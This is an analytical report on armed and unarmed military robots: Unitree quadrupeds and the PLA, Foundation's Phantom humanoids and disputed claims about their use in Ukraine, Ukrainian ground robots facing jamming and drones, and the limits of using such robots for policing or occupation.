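In August 2024, the US military presented a Vision 60 quadruped, made by the American company Ghost Robotics, with a gun for shooting down drones. Younten reports that the PLA wants to copy the idea. Choosing targets is much easier here than when shooting at people, since the software only has to tell a drone from a bird or a friendly aircraft. Aiming is harder because a drone is small and fast. Success against drones would be good evidence that a quadruped can aim, but not that it can tell a fighter from a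 civilian.

Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 Vision 60s, mainly to military and government customers, who use most of them for surveillance and searches in harsh conditions. Its first customer was the command that oversees the Navy SEALs. According to Army Recognition, Western experiments with armed four-legged robots have focused on guarding perimeters, sensing at a distance and entering rooms, and have not gone beyond trials and uses typical of police SWAT teams.

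Other armies mostly want quadrupeds for scouting and carrying supplies. In August 2024, an employee of a British military supplier demonstrated an unarmed robot dog called BAD One in Ukraine. It could inspect trenches and buildings' interiors with a thermal camera and carry up to 7 kg, according to AFP's *Ukraine recruits robot dogs to replace soldiers on its front line* (2024). The operator would not disclose how many were in use. India sent about 100 robot dogs to its high mountain borders in 2024 for surveillance and transport, Younten reports, and its army has looked into arming some of them against drones.

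The scouting robots are probably closer to useful police work than the armed ones, because American police already send robots into dangerous rooms before officers enter, and an unarmed robot can't shoot someone by mistake.

### How American research reached Unitree

The US Army helped pay for the research behind these robots. From 2010 to 2020, it funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories that worked on robotics. In 2016, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania replaced heavy central gearboxes with motors in a robot's legs, building on DARPA-funded work at MIT. In 2019, MIT's lab presented Mini Cheetah, a small, strong quadruped.

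Ben Katz, who helped develop Mini Cheetah, told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were almost identical to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter". Unitree says on its website that it developed its motors and controllers independently. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, cited the American work in his 2016 master's thesis, which also mentioned defence and security as possible applications. The researchers had published their findings, so Unitree did nothing underhand by using them. Joao Ramos, who worked in the same MIT lab, says that Unitree copied the shape and structure but did its own engineering for mass production.

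American companies did much less with the same research. A Vision 60 costs more than $165,000, while Unitree's Go2 starts at $1,600 and its larger B series is listed in the US at under $100,000. The cheapest Go2 may not be good enough for military work. The US Army has earmarked more than $60,000 for four Unitree robot dogs since 2023, or about $15,000 each, according to The Wire China. In a request for permission to buy two Go2s, the Army said American makers did not produce enough alternatives "of a satisfactory quality".

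### Unitree's customers and the 2022 pledge

Unitree says its robots are for civilian use and that it does not sell to the Chinese military. In 2022, Unitree and five other makers pledged not to arm general-purpose robots, but they committed to reviewing customers' intended uses only "when possible".

Less than a year later, the US Marines had put a rocket launcher on a Unitree robot, and the PLA later mounted rifles on Unitree robots. The armed robot in the Cambodian footage was a Unitree B1, according to Kharon, a research company that investigates links to sanctioned organisations. The PLA's April 2025 video, titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", shows a rifle on a Go2 and a close-up of Unitree's logo. *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of a newer Unitree model with wheels on its legs appeared at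 joint drills in Mongolia in summer 2026.

It is unclear how the PLA got the robots, but they may have come through universities. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers had licences for secret defence research or production, and one of them gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of its purchase. Younten writes that Unitree has confirmed supplying the PLA through universities, but the source for this, Kharon's article, contains no such confirmation and says Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions.

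Unitree could therefore be technically keeping its pledge while its robots end up carrying rifles. If it investigated further, it might not be able to publish what it found. In March 2025, China introduced rules on what people may disclose about the military, and Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, thinks Unitree could break the law by revealing what it knows.

The US House of Representatives reacted soon after the Cambodian exercise. In June 2024, it amended the annual defence bill to require the Pentagon to assess "the threat of rifle-toting robot dogs used by China". No member objected, though the Senate still had to agree. In May 2025, a House committee warned that Unitree robots were working in some American state prisons and could send data to China. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, called for a ban.

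In June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which limits what the US military can buy from it. In July, the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of foreign-made robots, but the ban covers only future models. Both measures reduce the risk of spying in the United States, but neither prevents the PLA or any other army from arming the Unitree robots it buys.

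## Humanoid robots sent to a war: the Phantom MK-1 in Ukraine

The quadrupeds in these exercises carried their guns on mounts. Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, is building a humanoid called Phantom and wants it to hold a rifle in its hands. In early 2026, the company announced that it had sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine. It called this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*. There is now good reason to think the robots never did any work in Ukraine, and they may not have entered the country.

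### How the story changed

The trip became widely known through *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026) in TIME magazine. The two robots went to Ukraine in February, "initially for frontline-reconnaissance support", according to the text reprinted in The Independent (Uganda) as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026). Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine and co-founder of Foundation, told TIME that he had found "a complete robot war" there.

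Other organisations repeated this without adding evidence. Ukraine's national news agency, Ukrinform, did so in *Ukraine receives humanoid robots for testing in combat conditions*. *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid Soldier Robots in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, recorded the delivery as a fact. Both appear to go back to the company's own statements, so they probably don't confirm the delivery independently.

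By April, the company's account no longer included reconnaissance. In Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*, Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, described a closed demonstration at an undisclosed location. It covered only "supply pickup", in which a robot carried supplies indoors so that no soldier had to risk being shot. Pathak said he did not want to overstate the test.

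He told the broadcaster CNBC that the US government had supported the tests and that Ukrainian officials had taken part, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026). Foundation went further with the BBC, saying that the Ukrainian military was testing the two robots, and Pathak said that the tests included weapons, according to Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*.

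In November, Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) contradicted all of this. Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, said they never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc later backed down by email, saying he had not meant to imply that one had.

It is unclear whether Smith meant the robots or the whole team. Both LeBlanc and Pathak have described the war as if they had seen it themselves, so the team may have gone in without the robots. If the company arranged a demonstration directly with an army unit, Brave1 might not have known about it. But LeBlanc's email is hard to discount, because as a co-founder he had good reason to defend the story, and he wrote the email before Foundation dismissed him on 25 November.

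The trip therefore gives no evidence about whether humanoids can work in a war zone. Even if Pathak's account is accurate, it shows very little, because he didn't say how many attempts there were, how far the robots went, or whether someone steered them.

### Rain, falls and a missing battery

The MK-1 would have been poorly suited to Ukraine in February. Humanoid Guide reports that it is not waterproof or dustproof and cannot get up after a fall. A Phantom collapsed more than once during TIME's visit to the company's headquarters.

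The robot is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 80 kg. It has eight cameras and five-fingered hands, and it walks at 1.7 metres per second, a brisk human pace, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. A language model turns instructions into movements, and the robot works partly on its own and partly under remote control. It costs about $150,000 to buy or $100,000 a year to lease. The much smaller Unitree G1 costs less than a tenth as much to buy.

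Most reports put the MK-1's payload at about 20 kg, but *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) gives Pathak's figure of 80 pounds (36 kg).

The reports also disagree about the battery. Humanoid Guide, summarising the BBC, says the MK-1 has none. Militarnyi, summarising CNBC, says its battery life is too short for large-scale use. TIME mentioned that the next model would have "larger battery packs", which suggests the MK-1 had smaller ones. Perhaps Foundation built some units with a battery and ran others from a cable. None of these reports gives a running time, so nobody can calculate from them how many MK-1s a guard post would need. If the two robots sent to Ukraine had no batteries, they could have carried supplies only as far as their cables reached.

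The hands are an even bigger limitation for a robot soldier. Foundation showed the BBC a Phantom handling children's blocks. In May, it released a video of one loading a mortar. Duncan (2026) writes in *Killer robots are on the horizon* that the robot "moves gingerly". When visitors watched the same task in July, the robot failed to finish it in 15 minutes, according to Focal News. A trained soldier needs a few seconds. Pathak himself calls a dexterous hand that is reliable, light and cheap "the big engineering hurdle".

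Phantom also has about 20 motors, and a fault in any one of them can disable it. If each motor independently has a 99% chance of getting through a mission, a humanoid with 20 motors would finish about 82% of its missions without a motor fault, compared with 96% for a vehicle with four motors. To match the vehicle, each of the humanoid's motors would have to fail about one-fifth as often.

### A $24 million contract that federal records do not show

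TIME reported that Foundation had research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force worth a combined $24 million. In April, Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* reported these as a single contract the company had recently secured. The report drew a lot of attention because Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the contracts "corruption in plain sight".

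Federal spending records show no $24 million contract with Foundation, according to Focal News. They do show four contracts worth $3.22 million in total (13% of the advertised sum) with Boardwalk Robotics, which Foundation bought a few months after its own launch. The $24 million figure may come from Boardwalk's research partner IHMC, the Florida institute that finished second in DARPA's 2015 contest. IHMC won an award a year earlier that was apparently about that size.

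WIRED similarly concluded in July that Foundation did not seem to have won any new government money by itself. When WIRED asked for details, Foundation listed two contracts inherited from Boardwalk and three that had come through IHMC.

The work Foundation inherited from Boardwalk was modest. In 2020, the Army gave Boardwalk $111,359 to research a humanoid that could resupply soldiers where ordinary ground vehicles cannot go, according to the award record for *SupplyBot*. Boardwalk finished that contract in October 2021, more than two years before Foundation existed.

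Foundation has also looked for work closer to policing. In August, Pathak said the company had demonstrated its technology to the Department of Homeland Security, and suggested that Phantoms could patrol rough country along the Mexican border and alert agents when they detect people. The department said it had no pilot, prime contract or other agreement with Foundation, according to *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026). Humanoids can fall, and cameras on towers and drones can already do much of this job.

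The company's production plans have shrunk too. It intended to build 40 robots in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 50,000 by the end of 2027, on total funding of roughly $21 million. Pathak hopes for a cost below $20,000 per robot once Foundation has built half a million. Even at that price, the 10,000 robots planned for 2026 would have cost

10,000 × $20,000 = $200 million,

nearly ten times what the company had raised. By September it had rolled out about ten robots. China's AgiBot had built 20,000 by then.

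According to Antipov (2026), in *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики*, the latest plan is to start series production in California in early 2027 with a few hundred robots and reach several thousand by the end of the year. Even this may be difficult, because Foundation has run short of money and paid wages late. A South Korean group, Base Group, is preparing to invest $150 million but has not completed the deal.

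Foundation's record is another reason for caution. In 2024, CNBC reported that the company's fundraising material described a $300 million order from General Motors. General Motors denied it, and LeBlanc said he was "embarrassed" that the material existed.

In the spring of 2026, Pathak told CNBC that he wanted the robots in the US military, and if necessary at the front, within 12 to 18 months. He told Business Insider that complex missions, such as seizing a particular person, were 5 to 10 years away. The two timelines are compatible if the first robots only carry supplies. Seizing a person is much closer to making an arrest, and even Pathak, who heads the most optimistic company in the field, doesn't expect robots to do that until the 2030s. Giuseppe Loianno, a roboticist at Berkeley, says the technology is "a decade or even more" behind what the market expects.

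### The MK-2

Foundation launched its next model, the MK-2, in November, seven months later than TIME had expected. It is 1.83 metres tall and weighs 88 kg. Antipov reports that it has a 3 kilowatt-hour battery that lasts four to six hours, protection against dust and water, and joint modules that soldiers or workers can replace on the spot. Parts and materials cost half as much as before.

Robert Griffin of IHMC, who once advised Boardwalk, told the BBC that six hours on a charge would be "very impressive" if the company could deliver it. If the robot needs two hours to recharge and 80% of the fleet works at any time, a round-the-clock post would take 1.7 to 1.9 robots, fewer than with the Unitree G1. At the MK-1's lease price of $100,000 a year, they would cost $167,000 to $188,000 annually. Private guards for the same post earn about $168,000, so the robots would cost about the same or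 up to 12% more. A ruler who doubts the guards' loyalty might pay the difference if the robots could do the job.

The most striking claim is that the MK-2 can carry 90 kg. Pathak says it is strong enough to pick up a human. The robot has to hold the load close to its body, though. A load in front of the robot moves the combined centre of mass forward by

load × distance ÷ (robot's mass + load).

If the robot holds 90 kg 20 cm in front of its own centre, its balance point moves forward by 90 × 20 ÷ 178 = 10 cm. At 40 cm, the balance point moves by 20 cm, and a robot whose feet reach only 12 cm forward would tip over unless it leaned back. A crate stays where the robot holds it, but a limp protester sags and slides, and a struggling one shifts their weight on purpose.

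Foundation Future Industries has published videos of the MK-2 lifting weights on a test rig and working in water and dust. No independent test has yet shown that it can carry its full load in bad weather. The software is also less developed than the hardware. In December, the company described its new AI system, Cortex II, as the next step, one that "turns a strong machine into a capable worker". Pathak says 60 demonstrations are enough for some tasks, which would be fewer than most of the household tasks described earlier seem to have needed.

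### The US Army's contest and China's military humanoids

The US Army is also looking into humanoids through a competition called xTechHumanoid. It wants robots that could help soldiers with reconnaissance, bomb disposal, logistics and other dangerous jobs, according to *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima's Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026). Under the rules, finalists would show their machines to a panel of military experts at a live event in August or September 2026. The Army offered up to two prizes of $75,000 for complete humanoids and up to three of $30,000 for humanoid parts, according to the U.S. Army's *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*.

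The Army announced five winners on 29 September. One of them was IHMC, with a humanoid called Alex, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*. Five winners suggests that the Army awarded every prize, for a total of

2 × $75,000 + 3 × $30,000 = $240,000,

or about the price of one and a half Phantoms. It may spend up to another $1.25 million on follow-on contracts. This pays for some research but not for a fleet. A prize also shows only that the judges preferred one entry to the others. It doesn't show that a soldier could rely on it.

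China's arms industry has gone at least as far. In August, People's Daily Online said Norinco, the maker of the robot wolves, would unveil a remotely controlled humanoid called Fuxi. At an event for military cadets in Nanjing, China also showed a humanoid that copies its operator's movements, according to The Next Web. Videos of a Chinese army of humanoids turned out to be AI-generated.

AVIC has published more detail about its missile-loading humanoid, the Fengxing-001. Global Times reports that it can jump 30 cm, walk with a 20 kg load and jog at 3 km/h. Most people walk faster than that, so it could not catch them.

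| | Phantom MK-1 | Phantom MK-2 | Fengxing-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and weight | 1.75 m, 80 kg | 1.83 m, 88 kg | 1.8 m, 80 kg |
| Load | About 20 kg in most reports | 90 kg, close to the body | 20 kg when walking, 15 kg when handling objects |
| Speed | 6 km/h, walking | Not published | 3 km/h, jogging |
| Running time | Not published | 4 to 6 hours | Not published |
| First jobs | Carrying supplies, reconnaissance | Heavy industry, military transport | Aircraft factories, loading missiles |

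AVIC staff say two or three of these robots could do a loading job that takes four to six workers. But three robots with a 15 kg limit each could lift only 45 kg together, and even a short-range air-to-air missile usually weighs 80 kg or more, so they would need a hoist or trolley to take most of the weight.

AVIC is also testing the robot as a pilot, in a version with no lower body. In a simulator, it has operated an aircraft in response to instructions. Turning an old aircraft into a drone normally means rebuilding its wiring and computers, and AVIC staff say putting a robot in the seat would cost a tenth as much.

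### Does the robot need a human shape?

The pilot illustrates the main argument for humanoids, which is that they can use what people have already built. The US military owns huge numbers of machine guns, grenade launchers and Humvees, and LeBlanc argues that a robot with hands could in principle use all of them.

A second argument for humanoids is that buildings suit human movement. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS says the stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors of a modern city could give humanoids an advantage over robots on tracks or four legs. One roboticist, who spoke to WIRED anonymously, pointed to the soldiers who died going from door to door in Fallujah and said a robot that goes in first is "so close to feasible" that it is surprising no army has one. TIME reported that Phantoms were due to join a Marine Corps course on breaking into buildings, where they would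 learn to place explosives on doors.

Griffin is more doubtful. A soldier may have to jump through a window without knowing what is behind it, land on uneven ground and start work at once in an unfamiliar building. People can also defeat an AI system by doing something odd. Dean Fankhauser of the robot marketplace Robozaps told the BBC that commercial humanoids can barely pack boxes in a warehouse, let alone open doors reliably.

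Cost is the other objection. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says the lesson of Ukraine is to adapt rapidly and build quickly and cheaply, and a humanoid is complex and expensive. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects tracked, flying and underwater robots to replace soldiers first. Such robots have begun to do so at the front, and Ukraine has called for 25,000 ground robots, according to RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line 'cavalry'* (2026). Scott Patterson, a former Marine who runs a laundry-robot company, watched Phantom's mortar video and concluded that the job needed an automatic turret instead.

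Patterson's point considerably weakens the argument about weapons, because attaching a rifle to a vehicle or a robot dog is far easier than building a hand that can aim and reload it. The argument about buildings is stronger. Ukraine's experience is weaker evidence against it, because much of the fighting there takes place in open country under constant watch from drones, while an occupying army or a police force works mostly in towns.

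Even in a town, few enforcement tasks need a humanoid robot. A robot dog can climb stairs and look into rooms, and a wheeled robot with arms can work at a checkpoint or in any building with a lift. A robot needs both legs and hands mainly to search an upstairs flat, or bring someone down from it, when the building has no lift.

Pathak argues that a robot entering a building first must also be "deadly", because enemies won't show themselves to a harmless one. That may be true when soldiers clear a house, but police usually want the people inside to surrender. American police already use unarmed robots to look around and talk to those people, which puts any child inside at far less risk than an armed robot would.

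## Ground robots under jamming and fire on the Ukrainian front

The Phantom humanoids may never have reached Ukraine, but thousands of wheeled and tracked robots work there. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, according to West Point's Modern War Institute. The front provides the best evidence so far on how robots cope in a *contested environment*, where people try to jam, hack, block, deceive or destroy them.

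### Thirty thousand missions a month

Ukrainian ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 31,769 in November, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The November total averages one mission every 82 seconds.

Units earn points for each documented mission and can exchange them for equipment, so better record-keeping may explain some of the growth in recorded missions. Much of the growth must be real, though, because the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May, as Bidochko reports in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026).

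The ministry's figures leave out mining and combat. An army officer quoted in The Insider's *Robots in arms* puts supply and evacuation at 47% of all missions and engineering, which includes laying and clearing mines, at about 25%. The rest are combat and special tasks. This split is at least a year old, since Small Wars Journal (2025) published the 47% figure in September 2025. Combat seems to be much rarer in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the most experienced users of ground robots. About 95% of its robot missions are supply or evacuation, and 2% are combat, according to Bidochko. If the whole army had the same mix, its robots would have fought in roughly

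31,769 ÷ 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 670 missions in November.

Losses vary widely from place to place. Near Pokrovsk, a supply robot survived only two trips on average. Another unit used a single robot for 18 trips in a month, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The institute also quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions the robots fail to arrive four times out of five.

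Ukraine accepts these losses because it would otherwise lose people. A ground robot costs $10,000 to $30,000, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). If a $20,000 robot carries 200 kg on each of two trips before a drone destroys it, delivery costs $50 per kilogram. That is a high price for drinking water, but the government pays about $340,000 in compensation for each soldier killed. In one case, the army lost six robots trying to reach a wounded soldier before a seventh brought him out alive after 33 days.

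Figures for Russian losses are less reliable. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022, as Vivdych reports in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. Some of the robots hit may have been repairable. By April 2026, analysts working from photographs and videos had confirmed the loss of 71 Russian and 207 Ukrainian ground robots, though many wrecks are never filmed.

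### Surrendering to a robot

In July 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a fortified Russian shelter in the Kharkiv region with aerial drones and two ground robots full of explosives. Its infantry waited about 5 km away. One robot blew up the entrance. As the other approached, the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign to surrender. Aerial drones escorted two of them to the nearest Ukrainian position, where Ukrainian troops took them prisoner. The infantry then occupied the shelter without firing a shot.

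People almost certainly steered the robots, although The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026) calls this an "automated attack". RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) reports that most ground robots in the war are still remotely operated. Servicing hardly mattered, because the robots were built for a one-way trip.

Three other Russians surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026, the Lowy Institute reports. In the village of Ternuvate, a robot with a machine gun fired at a building, and the Russian soldiers inside came out with their hands raised and lay down in front of it. President Zelensky announced in April 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured a position and taken prisoners without any infantry.

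So a robot without hands can take prisoners if they believe it will kill them and are willing to walk. The same threat could work against a gunman under siege, but it would not work on protesters who sit down in the road and doubt that the government will blow them up. The robot could then only carry out the threat or give up. As with the net launcher, people still have to take charge of whoever the robot catches.

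Robots have more trouble finishing an assault without people. When the Khartiia brigade attacked a position with ground robots and 50 aerial drones, it still had to send in soldiers to secure it, according to 404 Media. In November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported an attack by 28 armed ground robots near Lyman and claimed that Russian troops had repelled it, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Only the Russian side has described this attack, and it had an interest in reporting a success.

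### Six weeks at a crossroads

The best-known example of a robot holding ground is a Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. The 3rd Assault Brigade used it to block a village crossroads for 45 days in the second half of 2025. "Only the UGV [uncrewed ground vehicle] system was present at the position," its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said, according to Charter97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026). Zinkevych also commanded the July assault.

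Aerial drones watched the area for movement. Once someone had confirmed a threat, an operator about 10 km away fired the gun, so the robot did not choose its own targets. The robot's own cameras probably mattered more in bad weather. The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva reported that Russian groups tried to slip through in fog, rain and snow, when aerial drones could not see, and came under accurate fire each time.

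Two accounts, both originating with Zinkevych, differ on how often people serviced the robot. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, it drove forward each day and withdrew under cover each evening. According to Nasha Niva, operators pulled it back every two days to a point 4 km behind the front for maintenance that took up to four hours.

The difference matters for anyone who wants a robot to hold a post. Four hours of maintenance in every 48 gives a duty cycle of 44 ÷ 48 = 0.92. If the robot was away for 12 hours every night, its duty cycle was 0.5, and something else must have covered the crossroads in the dark. With 80% of the fleet in working order, as in the earlier examples, a round-the-clock post would take

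1 ÷ (0.92 × 0.8) ≈ 1.4 robots, or 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5.

It is also unclear how hard the Russians tried to get past. An army spokesperson described constant attacks, while The Insider mentions only "several fire missions" in six weeks. No shot hit the robot, and Russian intelligence apparently did not realise it was a machine. If so, the Russians had little reason to jam it, and the episode gives little evidence of how the robot would cope with an enemy who knew what it was. All the details come from the brigade and people close to it. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) carried the brigade's video.

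Still, the robot seems to have been useful for weeks with nobody beside it. Its task was simpler than running a checkpoint in an occupied town, where soldiers have to let most people through. Olena Kryzhanivska, the defence analyst who first reported the operation, says Ukrainians oppose letting robots decide whom to kill because children and elderly people still live in areas where the army operates.

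### How jamming breaks the link

A remotely operated robot listens for a radio signal from its operator. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is too strong, the robot can no longer make out the commands. Radio signals weaken with distance, so what matters is how close each transmitter is. In open space,

jammer's strength ÷ operator's strength, both measured at the robot = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

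Suppose a robot is 5 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer, and both transmit at the same power. The noise reaching the robot is then 5² = 25 times as strong as the commands. Near the ground, signals fade even faster with distance, so the jammer's advantage is greater. The noise also gets stronger relative to the commands as the robot drives towards the enemy.

Engineers can make a radio link harder to jam, for example by switching frequencies many times a second, but opposing forces adapt. RBC-Ukraine describes robots that the army approved in 2023. By September 2025, Russian forces could easily jam them and intercept their video.

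Many early robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 km through areas under constant drone attack. Crews therefore combine several kinds of control link.

| Link | Main advantage | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Simple equipment | Jammers, hills and buildings can cut it |
| Relay on an aerial drone | Reaches over hills and buildings | Another drone to fly, charge and protect |
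| Starlink satellite internet | Works at almost any distance | Poor video on slow connections, dependence on the provider, and vulnerability to newer Russian jammers |
| Fibre-optic cable | Jammers have no effect on it | Limited range, and explosions or rough ground can cut it |
| Limited autonomy | The robot can keep moving without a link | A more expensive onboard computer, and trouble with anything unexpected |

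Satellite links let operators control robots from much farther away. One small Ukrainian robot has a range of 500 metres from its controller where satellite navigation is unavailable, but its maker told Janes that with Starlink, an operator in Kyiv could drive it at the front.

Controlling robots by satellite makes the user dependent on the satellite company. Russian troops also used Starlink until February 2026, when a block on unregistered terminals cut most of them off. Their robots then regularly lost the signal in low ground, and some operators had to stay next to the machine they were controlling. A government that polices its own cities has its own networks, but an army occupying another country might need a foreign company's permission to keep its robot guards working.

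### Crews, mechanics and rescuers

No reliable figure exists for how many people each robot requires. Bidochko reports that each additional drone still generally needs another operator. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion told the Kyiv Independent that a ground robot needs a crew: "So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk."

The robot at the crossroads replaced three to six soldiers, according to Zinkevych. If its operators and the pilots of the aerial drone worked 12-hour shifts, two operators and two pilots would have been the minimum for round-the-clock cover. With mechanics, the total was probably close to the number of soldiers it replaced. (Some of the pilots would have been watching the area anyway.)

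Ground robots need more mechanics than videos of them show. Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of 10 to 12 people in their drone battalions, according to the Modern War Institute. New operators may need up to six weeks of training, and aerial drone pilots can't simply switch over, because ground vehicles meet far more obstacles. According to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*, crews in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade also spend hours charging batteries, and when a robot stops in the mud, soldiers walk several kilometres under threat from drones to recover it. Zinkevych considers it unacceptable to risk a life "for a piece of metal", and his unit sends another robot instead when it can.

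Some commanders expect much larger savings in personnel. Andriy Biletskyi, who leads the 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units could cut up to 30% of their frontline infantry by the end of 2026 and eventually up to 80%. His forecast is compatible with Yabchanka's experience if the infantry taken off the front line become operators and mechanics further back.

For a ruler worried about refusal, moving people to the rear may matter more than how many are needed. The Insider lists widespread desertion among the reasons Ukraine turned to robots, and someone who would run from a trench may be willing to work in a shelter 10 km away. Distance is less likely to persuade people who refuse on principle.

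### Robots that drive themselves

A robot that could drive itself would need less of its operator's attention. Reports in November 2026 described a Ukrainian robot that drove itself almost 20 km at the front. Troops had first scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D map, and the crew was free to watch for mines and Russian drones (Mukhina, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, 2026).

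The route took 17 hours, according to *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026). If that time covers the same 20 km, the average speed was about 1.2 km/h, including any stops. The manufacturer, Tencore, calls the trip a world first, but in an interview it had said only that an earlier combat mission was "maybe" the first.

This kind of autonomy covers steering along a known route. It would suit a guard robot that patrols the same fence every night, because someone has to map the fence only once, but it would not help a robot chase a suspect into an unfamiliar street. People still had to watch for danger, so the crew shrinks only if one person can watch several robots.

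In the United States, DARPA's RACER programme developed vehicles that drive themselves over rough ground, and Army engineers used one of its heavy vehicles in a demonstration in October 2025, according to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026). A year later, at Fort Knox in Kentucky, four uncrewed vehicles searched rolling country as a team. They detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, and a human operator had to approve every engagement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

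Here the robots drive, search and track on their own, while a person decides whether to fire. That would let one soldier guard a much larger area. But like the Chinese drills with robot wolves, the test provides little evidence that the machines can tell fighters from civilians.

The head of Ark Robotics estimates that no more than 1% of the technological systems used in combat in Ukraine are truly autonomous. Most systems that people call autonomous follow a set path or steer around simple obstacles.

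### Taking over a robot

Jamming can stop a robot, and hacking might let an attacker use it. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several Unitree robot dogs and humanoids, including the G1. It let someone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped replying. Unitree then said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

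An intruder with this much access could watch through the robot's cameras, switch it off or steer it. With a guard robot, the intruder could learn when a corridor is empty or drive the robot away from the door it protects. With an armed robot, the intruder could do much more harm.

A conspirator can bribe or threaten human guards, but usually has to win them over one by one, and any of them might report the attempt. A thousand robots with the same software share the same flaws, so a successful attack on one may work on all. A government could reduce the risk by keeping its robots off public networks and installing updates quickly, but that would give the technicians who maintain the software even more power.

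### From the front to a city street

A robot in a city should last much longer than two trips because civilians don't have artillery, but they can walk right up to it. In April 2017, a man attacked a Knightscope K5 in the company's car park. The robot's alarms sounded immediately, and police arrested him, according to Fortune (2017). The alarm was useful because employees were nearby.

Later that year, people threw a tarpaulin over the K5 at the San Francisco animal shelter, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors, according to the shelter's president. In 2023, 404 Media reported that two people had tried to steal a Serve Robotics delivery robot in Los Angeles and that the company gave its video to the police. Activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

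Such attacks may be rare, but they take very little equipment. Cameras probably deter someone acting alone, who risks arrest afterwards. They are less of a deterrent in a masked crowd. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo driverless taxis on fire, and the company suspended its service in the area.

The robot at the Ukrainian crossroads would have shot anyone who came close, so nobody threw a tarpaulin over it. A police robot that isn't allowed to shoot lacks that protection. A regime could let its robots shoot attackers, but it would then be killing people to save a machine that costs about as much as a car. It could instead send officers to guard the robots, as New York did at Times Square, but then the robots would save no labour.

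Radio links should be better in a city with good mobile coverage, though buildings can block a signal without any jammer. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute's article, operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. His team often lost contact when buildings or ditches came between them and the robot, and this was the most common reason the robot's missions failed. The team leader then had to disarm the bomb by hand. A government that shuts down mobile internet to stop protesters organising could also cut off its own robots, unless they have a separate network.

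An occupying army would face conditions closer to those at the front. Aerial drones destroy most of Ukraine's ground robots, and residents who resist an occupation could buy or build similar drones. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing two to five ground robots a day in late 2025. Replacing them at $20,000 each would cost $15 million to $37 million a year. Most armies could pay that, but they would also need a steady supply of new robots and enough crews to run them.

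## Remote-controlled guns at checkpoints and borders

The robot that held a Ukrainian crossroads for six weeks needed its tracks mainly to drive away for maintenance. Armies have long mounted similar guns on towers and border fences. In 2022, the Israeli army installed remote-controlled guns over a street and a refugee camp in the occupied West Bank to use against protesters. That is closer to occupation duty than anything the robots in Ukraine do.

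### Hebron and Al-Aroub

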